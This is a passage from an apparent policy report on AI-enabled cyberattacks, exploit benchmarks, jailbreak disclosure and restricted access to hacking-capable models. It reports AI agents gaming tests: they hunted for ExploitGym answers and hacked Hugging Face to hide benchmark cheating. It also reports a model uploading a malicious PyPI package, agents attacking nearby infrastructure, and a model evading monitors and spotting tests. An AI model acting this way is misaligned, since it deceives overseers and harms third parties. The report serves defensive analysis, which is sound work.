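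The best documented case is Artex, the framework that the FBI and Britain's NCSC warned about in November. Its developer, who goes by Autumn-27, released it on GitHub in the summer of 2026. Attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's 13 November alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The alert describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. It also describes a compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service that led to attempted logins to more than 2,250 customer accounts.

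CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the South Korean campaign to its servers in early October. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike thought the most likely suspect was a 26-year-old in China who had used both Artex and Anthropic's Claude Code. If that is right, one person with two widely available tools set off a national investigation. By then, at least nine banks had identified themselves as targets or been named in local press reports.

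The evidence linking Artex to some other incidents is weaker. eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that investigators found Artex on servers targeting Japanese companies and identified eight firms that had disclosed breaches. The tool's presence on those servers does not prove that it caused each breach. Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) notes that no evidence connected Artex with the outages that hit US banks, airports and Microsoft services that autumn, around the time of the FBI's alert.

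Spies also use Artex. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes one group that combined it with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the ConnectWise attack.

### The attacks on Thailand and Taiwan

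The attack on Thailand's finance ministry also looks like espionage, but it involved Hermes, a general-purpose assistant that anyone can download, rather than an agent built for penetration testing.

Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026), in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, describe 585 files that the attackers left exposed on a server between 9 and 13 July. The attackers had turned off the setting that makes the Hermes agent ask permission before running risky commands. The agent explored the ministry's network by itself, looking through files and for ways to gain more control. The researchers traced the activity back to at least mid or late June. They told Thailand's national response team on 15 July and waited the usual seven days before publishing.

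The attackers had compromised several ministry systems. The researchers found no sign that they had taken data out, and could not tell how they first got in. According to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, the ministry had not acknowledged the incident, though Thai officials soon announced stronger defences against AI agents. The account of the attack therefore relies on the attackers' own files, which are good evidence of what the agent did but leave its full effect uncertain.

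Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports a similar attack on Taiwan, in which an operator combined Hermes with OpenClaw, another open-source agent, and reached the national nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and a government email system. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack on 13 August without blaming a particular state.

These two attacks are a problem for any policy that concentrates on penetration testing tools. Even if a developer vetted every buyer of a product like Artex, a capable attacker could still assemble something similar from general-purpose agents. Happe and colleagues point out that approval prompts do not help either, because they protect honest users from accidents, while an attacker can approve everything.

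### Trying the old remedies on Artex

On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike published its findings, Autumn-27 announced that Artex would become closed source because of the misuse. The developer denied responsibility for any crimes and said there would be no more public versions or support. The withdrawal had little effect on copies already in circulation. By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet, and the FBI thought the number of installations was probably much higher.

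People had passed on some of those copies under new names. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families of modified versions. Someone also sells a paid edition, Artex Pro. One free copy, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a back door that let outsiders control the computer running it. Researchers found 62 installations of that copy online in early November, but found no public report of anyone using the back door. Withdrawing the original may have increased this danger, because people who still wanted Artex, including honest testers, had to get it from strangers.

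Fortra's legal strategy would be difficult to repeat against Artex. YAC News reports that Autumn-27 released the code under the AGPL-3.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, modify and share it as long as they pass on the source code. Most copies are therefore not pirated. The author might have a claim against a seller who broke the licence terms, but nobody could use copyright to remove Artex from circulation entirely. Police can still take down criminals' servers, and the 1,600 exposed panels are more than twice as many addresses as Operation Morpheus targeted. But investigators would have to work out which panels belong to lawful testers, and they would not have licence records like those that help distinguish Cobalt Strike's customers from people using pirated copies.

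Artex also can't be countered with a single patch, as EternalBlue could, because it does not depend on any single flaw. TrendAI found that AI attackers in Japan were still looking for the same kinds of weaknesses as before, but could now try thousands at once. Patching and removing default passwords still work, but an organisation has to do both everywhere, including on the forgotten supplier portals and old applications that the FBI says Artex is good at finding.

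FireEye's approach transfers better to Artex. ReversingLabs and the FBI have both published ways to recognise Artex, which they could do partly because copies were easy to obtain and study. For now, Artex is noisy enough to set off alarms. Its speed is the harder problem, since some intruders using it gained privileged access in under three hours. The FBI's 5 December notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) therefore recommends that organisations cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and have staff review the decision afterwards.

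The Artex framework contains no AI model of its own, so the company that provides one can watch for attacks and close the account, a control that older tools did not have. Providers can also limit their strongest models to vetted users. But Greig reports that the attackers the FBI examined mostly used DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which showed few safeguards. Amazon also found groups using Artex to steal other people's credentials for AI services, then using the stolen access to find more. Providers cannot monitor or cut off anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

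Whether Autumn-27 should have published Artex remains an open question. The FBI's December notice advises organisations to run automated tests on their networks, because occasional tests at human speed no longer show how they would withstand an automated attack. Many small organisations could only afford to do this with free tools. An author who releases such a tool to help them could publish detection rules with the first release and give security companies an early copy. These steps would let defenders start preparing before the first attack, though they would not stop a determined attacker.

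## Publishing benchmarks, attack prompts and transcripts

Researchers who measure AI hacking face a milder version of Autumn-27's decision. They must release data for other scientists to check their results, but much of that data is attacks or material for building them. Publishing a test's answers can also ruin the test, because later models may learn the answers.

### Benchmarks built from patched flaws

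Two of the largest public collections come from overlapping groups led by the University of California, Berkeley. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. An agent receives the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides the triggering input, and the agent must turn it into a working exploit. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 193 the Linux kernel and 185 V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

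CyberGym's data and code are public, and so is ExploitGym, which anyone can run against their own model, as the newsletter writer kenhuangus (2026) points out. CyberGym and ExploitGym both defend publication on the grounds that the flaws came from public sources and already had patches, which in CyberGym's case were at least three months old. They treat new discoveries differently. The CyberGym researchers privately reported the 34 zero-days found in their experiments and withheld the triggering inputs until a patch appeared or 90 days had passed.

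Some researchers publish exploits before the flaws are fixed. In June 2026 a pseudonymous researcher began posting a collection called Exploitarium, which grew to more than 30 exploits for unpatched flaws in projects such as the Linux kernel and the VLC media player. The maintainers had received no warning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Behind 'Exploitarium' Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*.

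Choosing patched flaws is much safer than that, but it does not remove the risk. As NotPetya showed, many machines can remain unpatched three months after a patch is released. While testing agents on CyberGym, the researchers also found 18 cases in which the original patch had not fully fixed the flaw, and one of these still affected the latest version of the software.

Still, the tasks probably don't help a capable attacker much. Attackers routinely study patches to work out what they fix, so they could already find the flaws in these collections. Many exploits written for ExploitGym would also fail in practice, because the main experiments ran with standard defences off. When Wang and colleagues turned the defences on and re-ran the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

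The bigger concern may be that a developer can train a model on a large set of hacking tasks with automatic scoring, rewarding it for each exploit that works. Patching the flaws does not prevent this, because the model learns a skill that it can use on other software.

### How public answers spoil a test

A model can do well on a public test because it saw the answers in training or because it can look them up. CyberGym checked for the first problem by comparing four models' success on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. It found no statistically significant difference. But GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones, and with only 142 newer flaws the comparison could have missed a real effect.

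ExploitGym took more precautions. Some of its kernel tasks came from a Google programme that supplies complete exploits and detailed write-ups. ExploitGym reduced each exploit to an input that only triggers the flaw, and removed the exploitation details from the description. The originals remain available, so this protects the test more than it protects Linux users. Complete exploits are very hard to write, and ExploitGym notes that lacking them for many tasks helps to keep answers out of training data. Its own tests blocked almost all internet access except for installing software, partly to stop agents from searching for answers. An AI judge then checked whether each agent had used the assigned flaw.

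Keeping answers private does not stop agents from looking for them. OpenAI reported in July that its agents had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of ExploitGym solutions, although they focused more on the scorer. Anyone who stores private answers on a connected server therefore has to defend them against the models taking the test as well as human thieves.

Despite these problems, there is a good case for public benchmarks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it, so the company had the model search for new zero-days and write exploits for them. That approach produces dangerous material, and outsiders can't examine most of it until the software makers release patches. A benchmark of old flaws is safer and lets laboratories compare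 results.

Anthropic has since released its own benchmark of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The updated version uses 12 attacks that became public after the tested models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. But this protection is temporary, because the next generation of models may train on reports of the same attacks.

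### Testing on undisclosed flaws

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether AI models are better at exploiting flaws or repairing them, using only problems with no public answers. Four of their five test environments were built around flaws they had investigated themselves, and the fifth around a modified protocol they constructed. They had reported the real flaws privately, and some were still unpatched during the tests.

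Agents received an attack task and a repair task for each flaw, and fixed grading programs scored their work from 0 to 1. Across seven combinations of model and supporting software, attack scored higher in three environments and repair in two. The largest gap was between 0.60 for attack and 0.08 for repair. With all five environments weighted equally, attack scored 0.16 higher than repair.

The researchers also tested three systems on 209 publicly known flaws:

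- GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178.
- Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120.
- GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175, a difference that could be due to chance.

After an agent had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 checks (18%), though some of these checks involved unfinished repairs. In a separate experiment, attackers could read each new patch before responding and won 115 of 117 rounds. That figure exaggerates their skill, because the attacker also won whenever the repair broke the program.

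Heldt and colleagues withheld the private targets, exploit instructions, patches and raw transcripts, and replaced the names of the weakness types with group numbers. But they released anonymised results for each task and the scripts that analyse them, so anyone can recompute the published tables and check for arithmetic errors or misleading averages.

Outsiders cannot use this material to rerun the tests or check whether the graders were fair. The attack and repair tasks had different criteria for success, so a grader that was too strict about repairs could make attackers appear to have an advantage. Readers also have to trust the researchers that no solutions were public, and they cannot tell how much secrecy affected the scores. GPT-5.5 exploited 96% of the public flaws, far above the average attack score in any private environment, but the researchers warn that the two collections also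 differed in difficulty, systems and scoring.

Secrecy was limited even during the study, because the researchers used models hosted on other companies' servers and had to send those companies material about flaws that were not public. Anyone who repeats this design should find out what the model provider keeps and who can read it.

The researchers offer controlled access to their environments so that others can check the work. OpenCyberRange already does this with *PostExploitBench*, a collection of hacking tests. Its owners review each applicant by hand and forbid redistribution or any use in training. These terms give honest researchers access, but the owners would struggle to detect a breach, and a single leaked copy could end the arrangement.

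Heldt and colleagues had two reasons for secrecy, and one will stop applying before the other. Once users have installed a patch, publishing the exploit does little harm, but it still spoils the test for later models. A benchmark owner could release some tasks after the patches are out, so that outsiders can inspect the graders, and keep the rest for future tests.

### Attack prompts

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., July 2023) is the best-known example of publishing attacks on AI models. It describes a program that generates strings of text which, when added to a harmful request, make a model more likely to comply. Zou and colleagues developed the strings on open-weight models and found that some also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. They published the method, the code and some examples.

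Before publication, the researchers told the companies that hosted the closed models about the attack. They expected some of the published examples to stop working as a result, but were unsure whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness. They defended full disclosure by arguing that the method was simple, that it resembled earlier published work, and that any determined team would think of it. Since many handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating, they thought theirs would add little harm for the time being. They warned that the danger would grow as people gave models the power to act.

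That was a reasonable argument in 2023, when a jailbroken chatbot mostly produced text that people could find elsewhere. It is weaker now that some models can break into a company network by themselves. Publishing the code also had more lasting effects than publishing the examples, because a developer can quickly block a known string, but someone with the code can try to generate another.

Researchers have fewer established ways to report a jailbreak than a software flaw. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer any concrete way to report one. Both pay for jailbreaks that get models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Even with those contacts, he finds that companies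 dispute how severe a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for a fix and do not promise to act.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and reported on its progress in February 2026. The agreement lets one company warn its competitors about an attack without publishing it, but it does not settle what outside researchers may publish or when.

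In November 2026 the Forum proposed a scheme for grading jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The scheme grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. A jailbreak can rate high on one of these and low on another. For example, a prompt that makes a model swear on any topic has a wide scope and is easy to use, but it gives an attacker almost no capability. A method that takes days of expert work and unlocks only help with attacking a power grid could be far more dangerous.

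A shared scale would give researchers and developers common terms for the disputes that Gleave describes, and could support rules such as a longer publication delay for the most severe cases. But someone would have to assign the grades, and developers have an interest in low ones. The capability gained from a jailbreak will also change over time, since attackers gain less from it once they can get the same help from an open-weight model.

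Anthropic had already published an early draft of its own severity framework, which it worked on with partners in its restricted-access programme, Project Glasswing. Alongside the draft, it listed in detail which harms the cyber classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model are designed to block and which they are not. Researchers can see from the list what counts as a genuine failure, but attackers can also see which requests the classifiers will allow.

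Testers can also report how well safeguards hold without publishing the attack prompts. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. In July, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives success rates for attacks on dozens of models and keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. Such figures can help a customer choose a model or put public pressure on a developer to fix one, but they don't let another laboratory check whether the attacks were any good.

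### Transcripts and incident reports

Anthropic publicly released one transcript from its four incidents so that others could build on its analysis. The transcript is from the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Anthropic gave METR private access to the other transcripts.

Readers can use the released transcript to judge whether Mythos 5 honestly mistook the real internet for a simulation. It shows, for example, that when the model saw signs of the real internet, it several times noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. Readers can't test Anthropic's other evidence from the transcript alone, because the replays require access to the model and studying its internal activity requires the weights.

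By the time of publication, the specific attack was of little use to criminals because PyPI had long since removed the package and Anthropic had notified the affected parties. The transcript still shows how a capable agent plans and persists, and patches can't undo that disclosure.

Some of the other transcripts would be harder to publish because they involve a real company's live data or one person's private information. Anthropic could remove those details, but readers need roughly the same information the model had to judge whether it should have recognised a real system, so heavy redaction would defeat part of the purpose of publishing.

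One argument for detailed incident reports is that the first account was often wrong. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* called OpenAI's August account "the latest story change". Anthropic, which had limited its first analysis to disclose its incidents quickly, also revised its explanation within weeks. If companies published more evidence at the start, outsiders could correct such mistakes sooner. The agents' instructions, which Forlini complained OpenAI had left out, are a good example of such evidence because instructions are usually much safer to release than commands.

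Publishing more detail could make future tests less reliable, as well as helping attackers and exposing victims. Developers now build tests from past incidents, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 run. A future model trained on the published transcript might recognise the test and behave well only for that reason.

Giving a few outsiders access can replace some publication. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 patched V8 flaws, and gave every transcript to the benchmark's authors, who verified the results. Cheng and colleagues report that in one run Mythos Preview wrote a highly reliable exploit for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. A transcript from a test on old, public flaws can therefore contain a better attack than any in circulation.

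ExploitGym's results were checked less thoroughly. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, reviewed most models' successes, and people settled the disagreements. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests itself, and only a Claude judge reviewed them. In a comparison with human experts on 58 cases, the Claude judge made two mistakes, both times crediting an agent with using the assigned flaw when it had used another. The effect on Mythos Preview's score is probably small, but giving outsiders access to the transcripts could remove the doubt.

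### What to release in place of the attack

The main outputs differ in who would want them and in how long they stay useful:

| Output | Who gains if it leaks | How quickly a patch or retraining reduces its value | What to publish instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of an unpatched flaw | Attackers who can write their own exploit | Little until a patch exists, then gradually as users install it | The number of flaws found, with details after the fix |
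| Working exploit | Almost any attacker | Over weeks or months, and never on machines that nobody updates | The patch, detection rules and the model's success rate |
| Captured credentials | Anyone who can reach the owner's systems | Not at all, though the owner can cancel them at once | The type of credential and how it was exposed |
| Individual jailbreak | Anyone with access to the model | Quickly if the developer updates a hosted model, but not on downloaded copies of an open-weight model | A severity grade, a success rate or the cost of the attack |
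| Program that generates jailbreaks | Attackers who want new prompts after each fix | Slowly, because blocking one prompt leaves the program usable | A general description and results for each model |
| Benchmark answers | Developers and agents seeking a higher score, and some attackers | Patching protects users but does not restore the test | Scores, grading rules and a sample of retired tasks |
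| Full transcript | Attackers who want instructions, and anyone interested in the victim's data | Unevenly, because a patch makes only some of the contents obsolete | A timeline, the agent's instructions, redacted extracts and access for reviewers |

A single waiting period, such as the usual 90 days, therefore suits some outputs much better than others. Ninety days gives a software maker time to fix a flaw, but it is needlessly long for a password that its owner has already cancelled. It may be too short for a program that generates jailbreaks, since the developer may still have no complete fix when the period ends.

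## Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to hacking-capable models

A developer can also withhold the model that produces the attacks. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave the model to selected companies and open-source organisations through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. OpenAI now sells its strongest general models to ordinary customers with most of their hacking ability blocked, and removes some of the blocks for users who pass an identity check.

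### The evidence for withholding the model

Anthropic worried more about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. Cheng and colleagues write that the model could build the components of an attack and combine them into a complete one, and that this was a primary reason for the limited rollout.

The best-known evidence is a test on Firefox. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in the browser's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla has since fixed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

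Both models had an easy target, a program that imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages but lacked the browser's sandbox and other layers of defence. Anthropic had said that Firefox's full defences would have been effective against the earlier Opus 4.6 exploits, and Mythos Preview scored much lower on ExploitGym with standard defences turned on. The figure of 181 also counts successes, not separate flaws, and Anthropic did not say how many attempts Mythos Preview made. So the Firefox test is good evidence of a large jump between the two models, but it does not show that Mythos Preview could take over the computers of people using Firefox.

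Another of Anthropic's tests used about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash a model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single crash at level 3. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten separate targets, all fully patched. In other work, Mythos Preview combined four flaws in a web browser into an attack that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

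Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. If that is typical, many people without security expertise could have misused a public release. The model's ability to write exploits came from general improvements in coding and reasoning rather than from specific training, and every rival was pursuing the same improvements.

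Most of this evidence comes from the model's developer, though Mythos Preview also outperformed every earlier model in AISI's tests on a simulated company network.

### Who got access and on what terms

The eleven launch partners included three large cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google), the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the units of text a model processes). Anthropic expected partners to search their own and open-source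 code for flaws and to run penetration tests. Partners were to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access to the model.

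Neither announcement describes those requirements in detail or explains how Anthropic monitors what partners do with the model. The omission matters because an approved partner's employee could misuse the model, or a thief could use the employee's account. Anthropic has one advantage over Fortra, which also vetted its customers but could not stop criminals from pirating Cobalt Strike. Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview over the internet, through Anthropic or a large cloud provider, and never hold a copy. Anthropic can therefore close a misused account if someone notices the misuse.

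On 6 October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with a broader one, its expanded Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals apply for whichever of the program's three tiers suits their work. Every tier includes Claude Mythos 5.1, and qualifying users face fewer cyber classifiers. Glasswing members moved to a tier called Specialized Access.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

Searching for flaws had become cheap. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. At that price, $100 million would pay for 5,000 searches that size. People still had to check most of the results.

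For flaws that Anthropic finds itself, a second Mythos Preview agent first discards the trivial ones. Contractors then check the most severe reports by hand before anyone sends them to a maintainer. By April they had reviewed 198 reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. That is encouraging, but the contractors reviewed the most severe reports first, so the result may not hold for the thousands of others.

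When Carlini and colleagues published these figures, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found. This was partly because maintainers were slow and partly because Anthropic was holding reports back for human review to avoid flooding them. Anthropic has said it may eventually have to relax this review and has promised to announce any such change beforehand.

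Anthropic's disclosure deadline is 90 days plus a further 45, counted from when it reports a flaw. A flaw that the model has found but that is still waiting for a contractor therefore has no deadline. Anthropic has published cryptographic hashes of some of its unreleased reports and exploits. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that reveals nothing useful about the contents but changes if anyone alters them. When Anthropic releases a file, outsiders can confirm that the company had it in April. Carlini and colleagues concede that, until then, the file behind a hash could be empty.

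By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. In its June announcement, Anthropic did not say how many had been confirmed or patched, but said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them.

Firefox shows how fast a well-staffed project can move. Its chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that version 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview (quoted in Willison, 2026). That was two weeks after Glasswing launched, although Mozilla had begun work earlier. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that Mozilla's security advisory credits Claude with only three CVEs, or entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Both counts can be right, because one entry can cover many fixes and minor flaws may not get an entry. The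 271 figure therefore shouldn't be taken as the number of ways to take over a Firefox user's computer.

Volunteer maintainers can't respond like that. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, one twenty-fifth of what it set aside for usage credits. The comparison is a little unfair, since partners also use credits to write patches and maintainers can apply for access themselves. But somebody who knows the project still has to review each patch. Anthropic said in June that it was talking to third parties about reviewing and patching open-source flaws on a much larger scale, and was trying to make its reports easier to act on.

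Maintainers also hear from more than one laboratory. OpenAI said in August that one of its models had found over 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater privileges. In November another OpenAI model produced evidence of 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Some may have been in code written since the spring, but Mythos Preview had examined the browser only seven months earlier. This suggests that a single round of repairs does not protect widely used software from the next model.

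### OpenAI's verified users and its "Critical" rating

OpenAI was already vetting users when Anthropic announced Glasswing. In April, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for defensive work, to vetted defenders, organisations and researchers. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* describes a tiered system meant to widen access for verified users while adding controls as the models improved.

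By August, OpenAI's Daybreak programme had two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue gives approved users the company's general models without the filters that screen hacking requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use, restricts what they may do, and requires them to attest legally to their purpose. Since 1 September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

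The two tiers differ greatly. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of an internal set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. With Daybreak Blue it complied with 2.0%, because the model had learned in training to refuse such work and removing the outer filters did not change that. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%, so once someone is in Daybreak Red, the model itself will stop very little, and safety depends on the vetting and monitoring. OpenAI also advises members to run their agents in isolated environments, and it strongly encourages but does not require them to have a second model review risky actions.

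OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. It rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High. A model reaches the top rating, Critical, if it can either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

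GPT-6 Astra was the first to get that rating. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but worried that the answers had been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and it found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. In expert-led assessments, it also built complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

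OpenAI delayed the model, strengthened its safeguards, and then released it anyway:

| Release date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it at launch | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved Daybreak Red users | High |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | General customers, with advanced security work limited to a small group of testers | Critical |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Critical |
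| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Subscribers to several paid plans, and developers | Critical |

OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical if it shows that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, a judgement it makes itself. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers to check what gets past that training, and looks for abuse afterwards and disrupts it. The model behaves more strictly for accounts that seem risky. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for signs that the model is exceeding its authority, and can stop it automatically.

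OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face attack, using a simulation with the hardest ExploitGym tasks and some tempting infrastructure nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is an improvement in test behaviour, but Astra might have recognised the simulation. The same safety overview reports that Astra's written reasoning is less informative than Sol's, and that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when researchers told it to try.

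Some of these safeguards got worse with the next release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with a model. OpenAI found that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks and recovered part of the loss by adjusting what the models refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview. Within eight months, customers in general could pay to use a model that had also beaten a much harder AISI range than the one Mythos Preview finished in April. Customers get the model with filters, but AISI tested it without them. The safety of the release depends on how often attackers get past those filters,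 and OpenAI reports that about one request in twelve did so on its own set of jailbreaks.

OpenAI still restricts access to its specialised models. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers. The model's ability to write exploits may be part of the reason. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the launch, it wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities it had reproduced, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, which helps keep the agent from straying outside that scope but does not protect against a user who sets a criminal one.

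### Companies as gatekeepers

The case for restriction is that defenders need time to repair flaws before anyone else finds them, and early access gives them that time. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to favour defenders in the end, as fuzzers did despite early fears that they would mostly help attackers. But they think attackers could have the advantage for a while if laboratories release models carelessly.

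Critics object that restricting access lets a few companies decide who gets to defend themselves. The first Glasswing list included some of the richest firms in the world, among them sellers of security products whose competitors were left out. A company chooses the members, can remove them, and has a commercial interest in both decisions. Anthropic seems to accept some of this criticism, since it suggested at the launch that an independent body might be the right one to run such projects in the long term.

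Restricting access can leave out many defenders. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced capabilities. It had given access to about 200 organisations, or at most about one for every thousand in that group, if "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000.

Whether organisations without access are worse off depends on where their weaknesses are. A hospital that runs Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes without using Mythos Preview itself, and the same is true of any shared software that a partner fixes. But a partner cannot fix the hospital's in-house booking system or its badly configured router, so for those the hospital needs a capable model or someone who has one. Defenders outside the programmes also run into filters meant to stop criminals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new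 model* (2026) reports that many were getting high refusal rates from the leading models, and Hugging Face had to turn to a Chinese open-weight model during an attack.

This objection has weakened somewhat since April. Anthropic and OpenAI now both take applications from security professionals outside the largest firms. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes approved partners, such as the consultancy Accenture, that can build the models into security services they sell, so a small organisation could benefit without being vetted itself. However, each such service adds a company whose staff and password security OpenAI has to trust.

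Wider access does not settle who should have the power to exclude people. The companies share that power with the US government. Anthropic has reported that a US export control directive suspended all access to two of its later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rejected applicants would have a better case for appeal if companies published their criteria and the number of people they turned down. Neither Anthropic's Glasswing announcements nor OpenAI's August description of Daybreak gives a number of rejections.

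### Confining the agents to audited ranges

Terry Yue Zhuo and colleagues propose different controls in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026). They think AI-driven attacks are inevitable because filters and refusal training cannot constrain an attacker who runs an open-weight model or builds one. They argue that defenders should therefore develop their own offensive agents and learn from them first. These agents would work only inside audited cyber ranges, developers would release them in stages according to their capability, and their findings would be used to build agents that can only defend.

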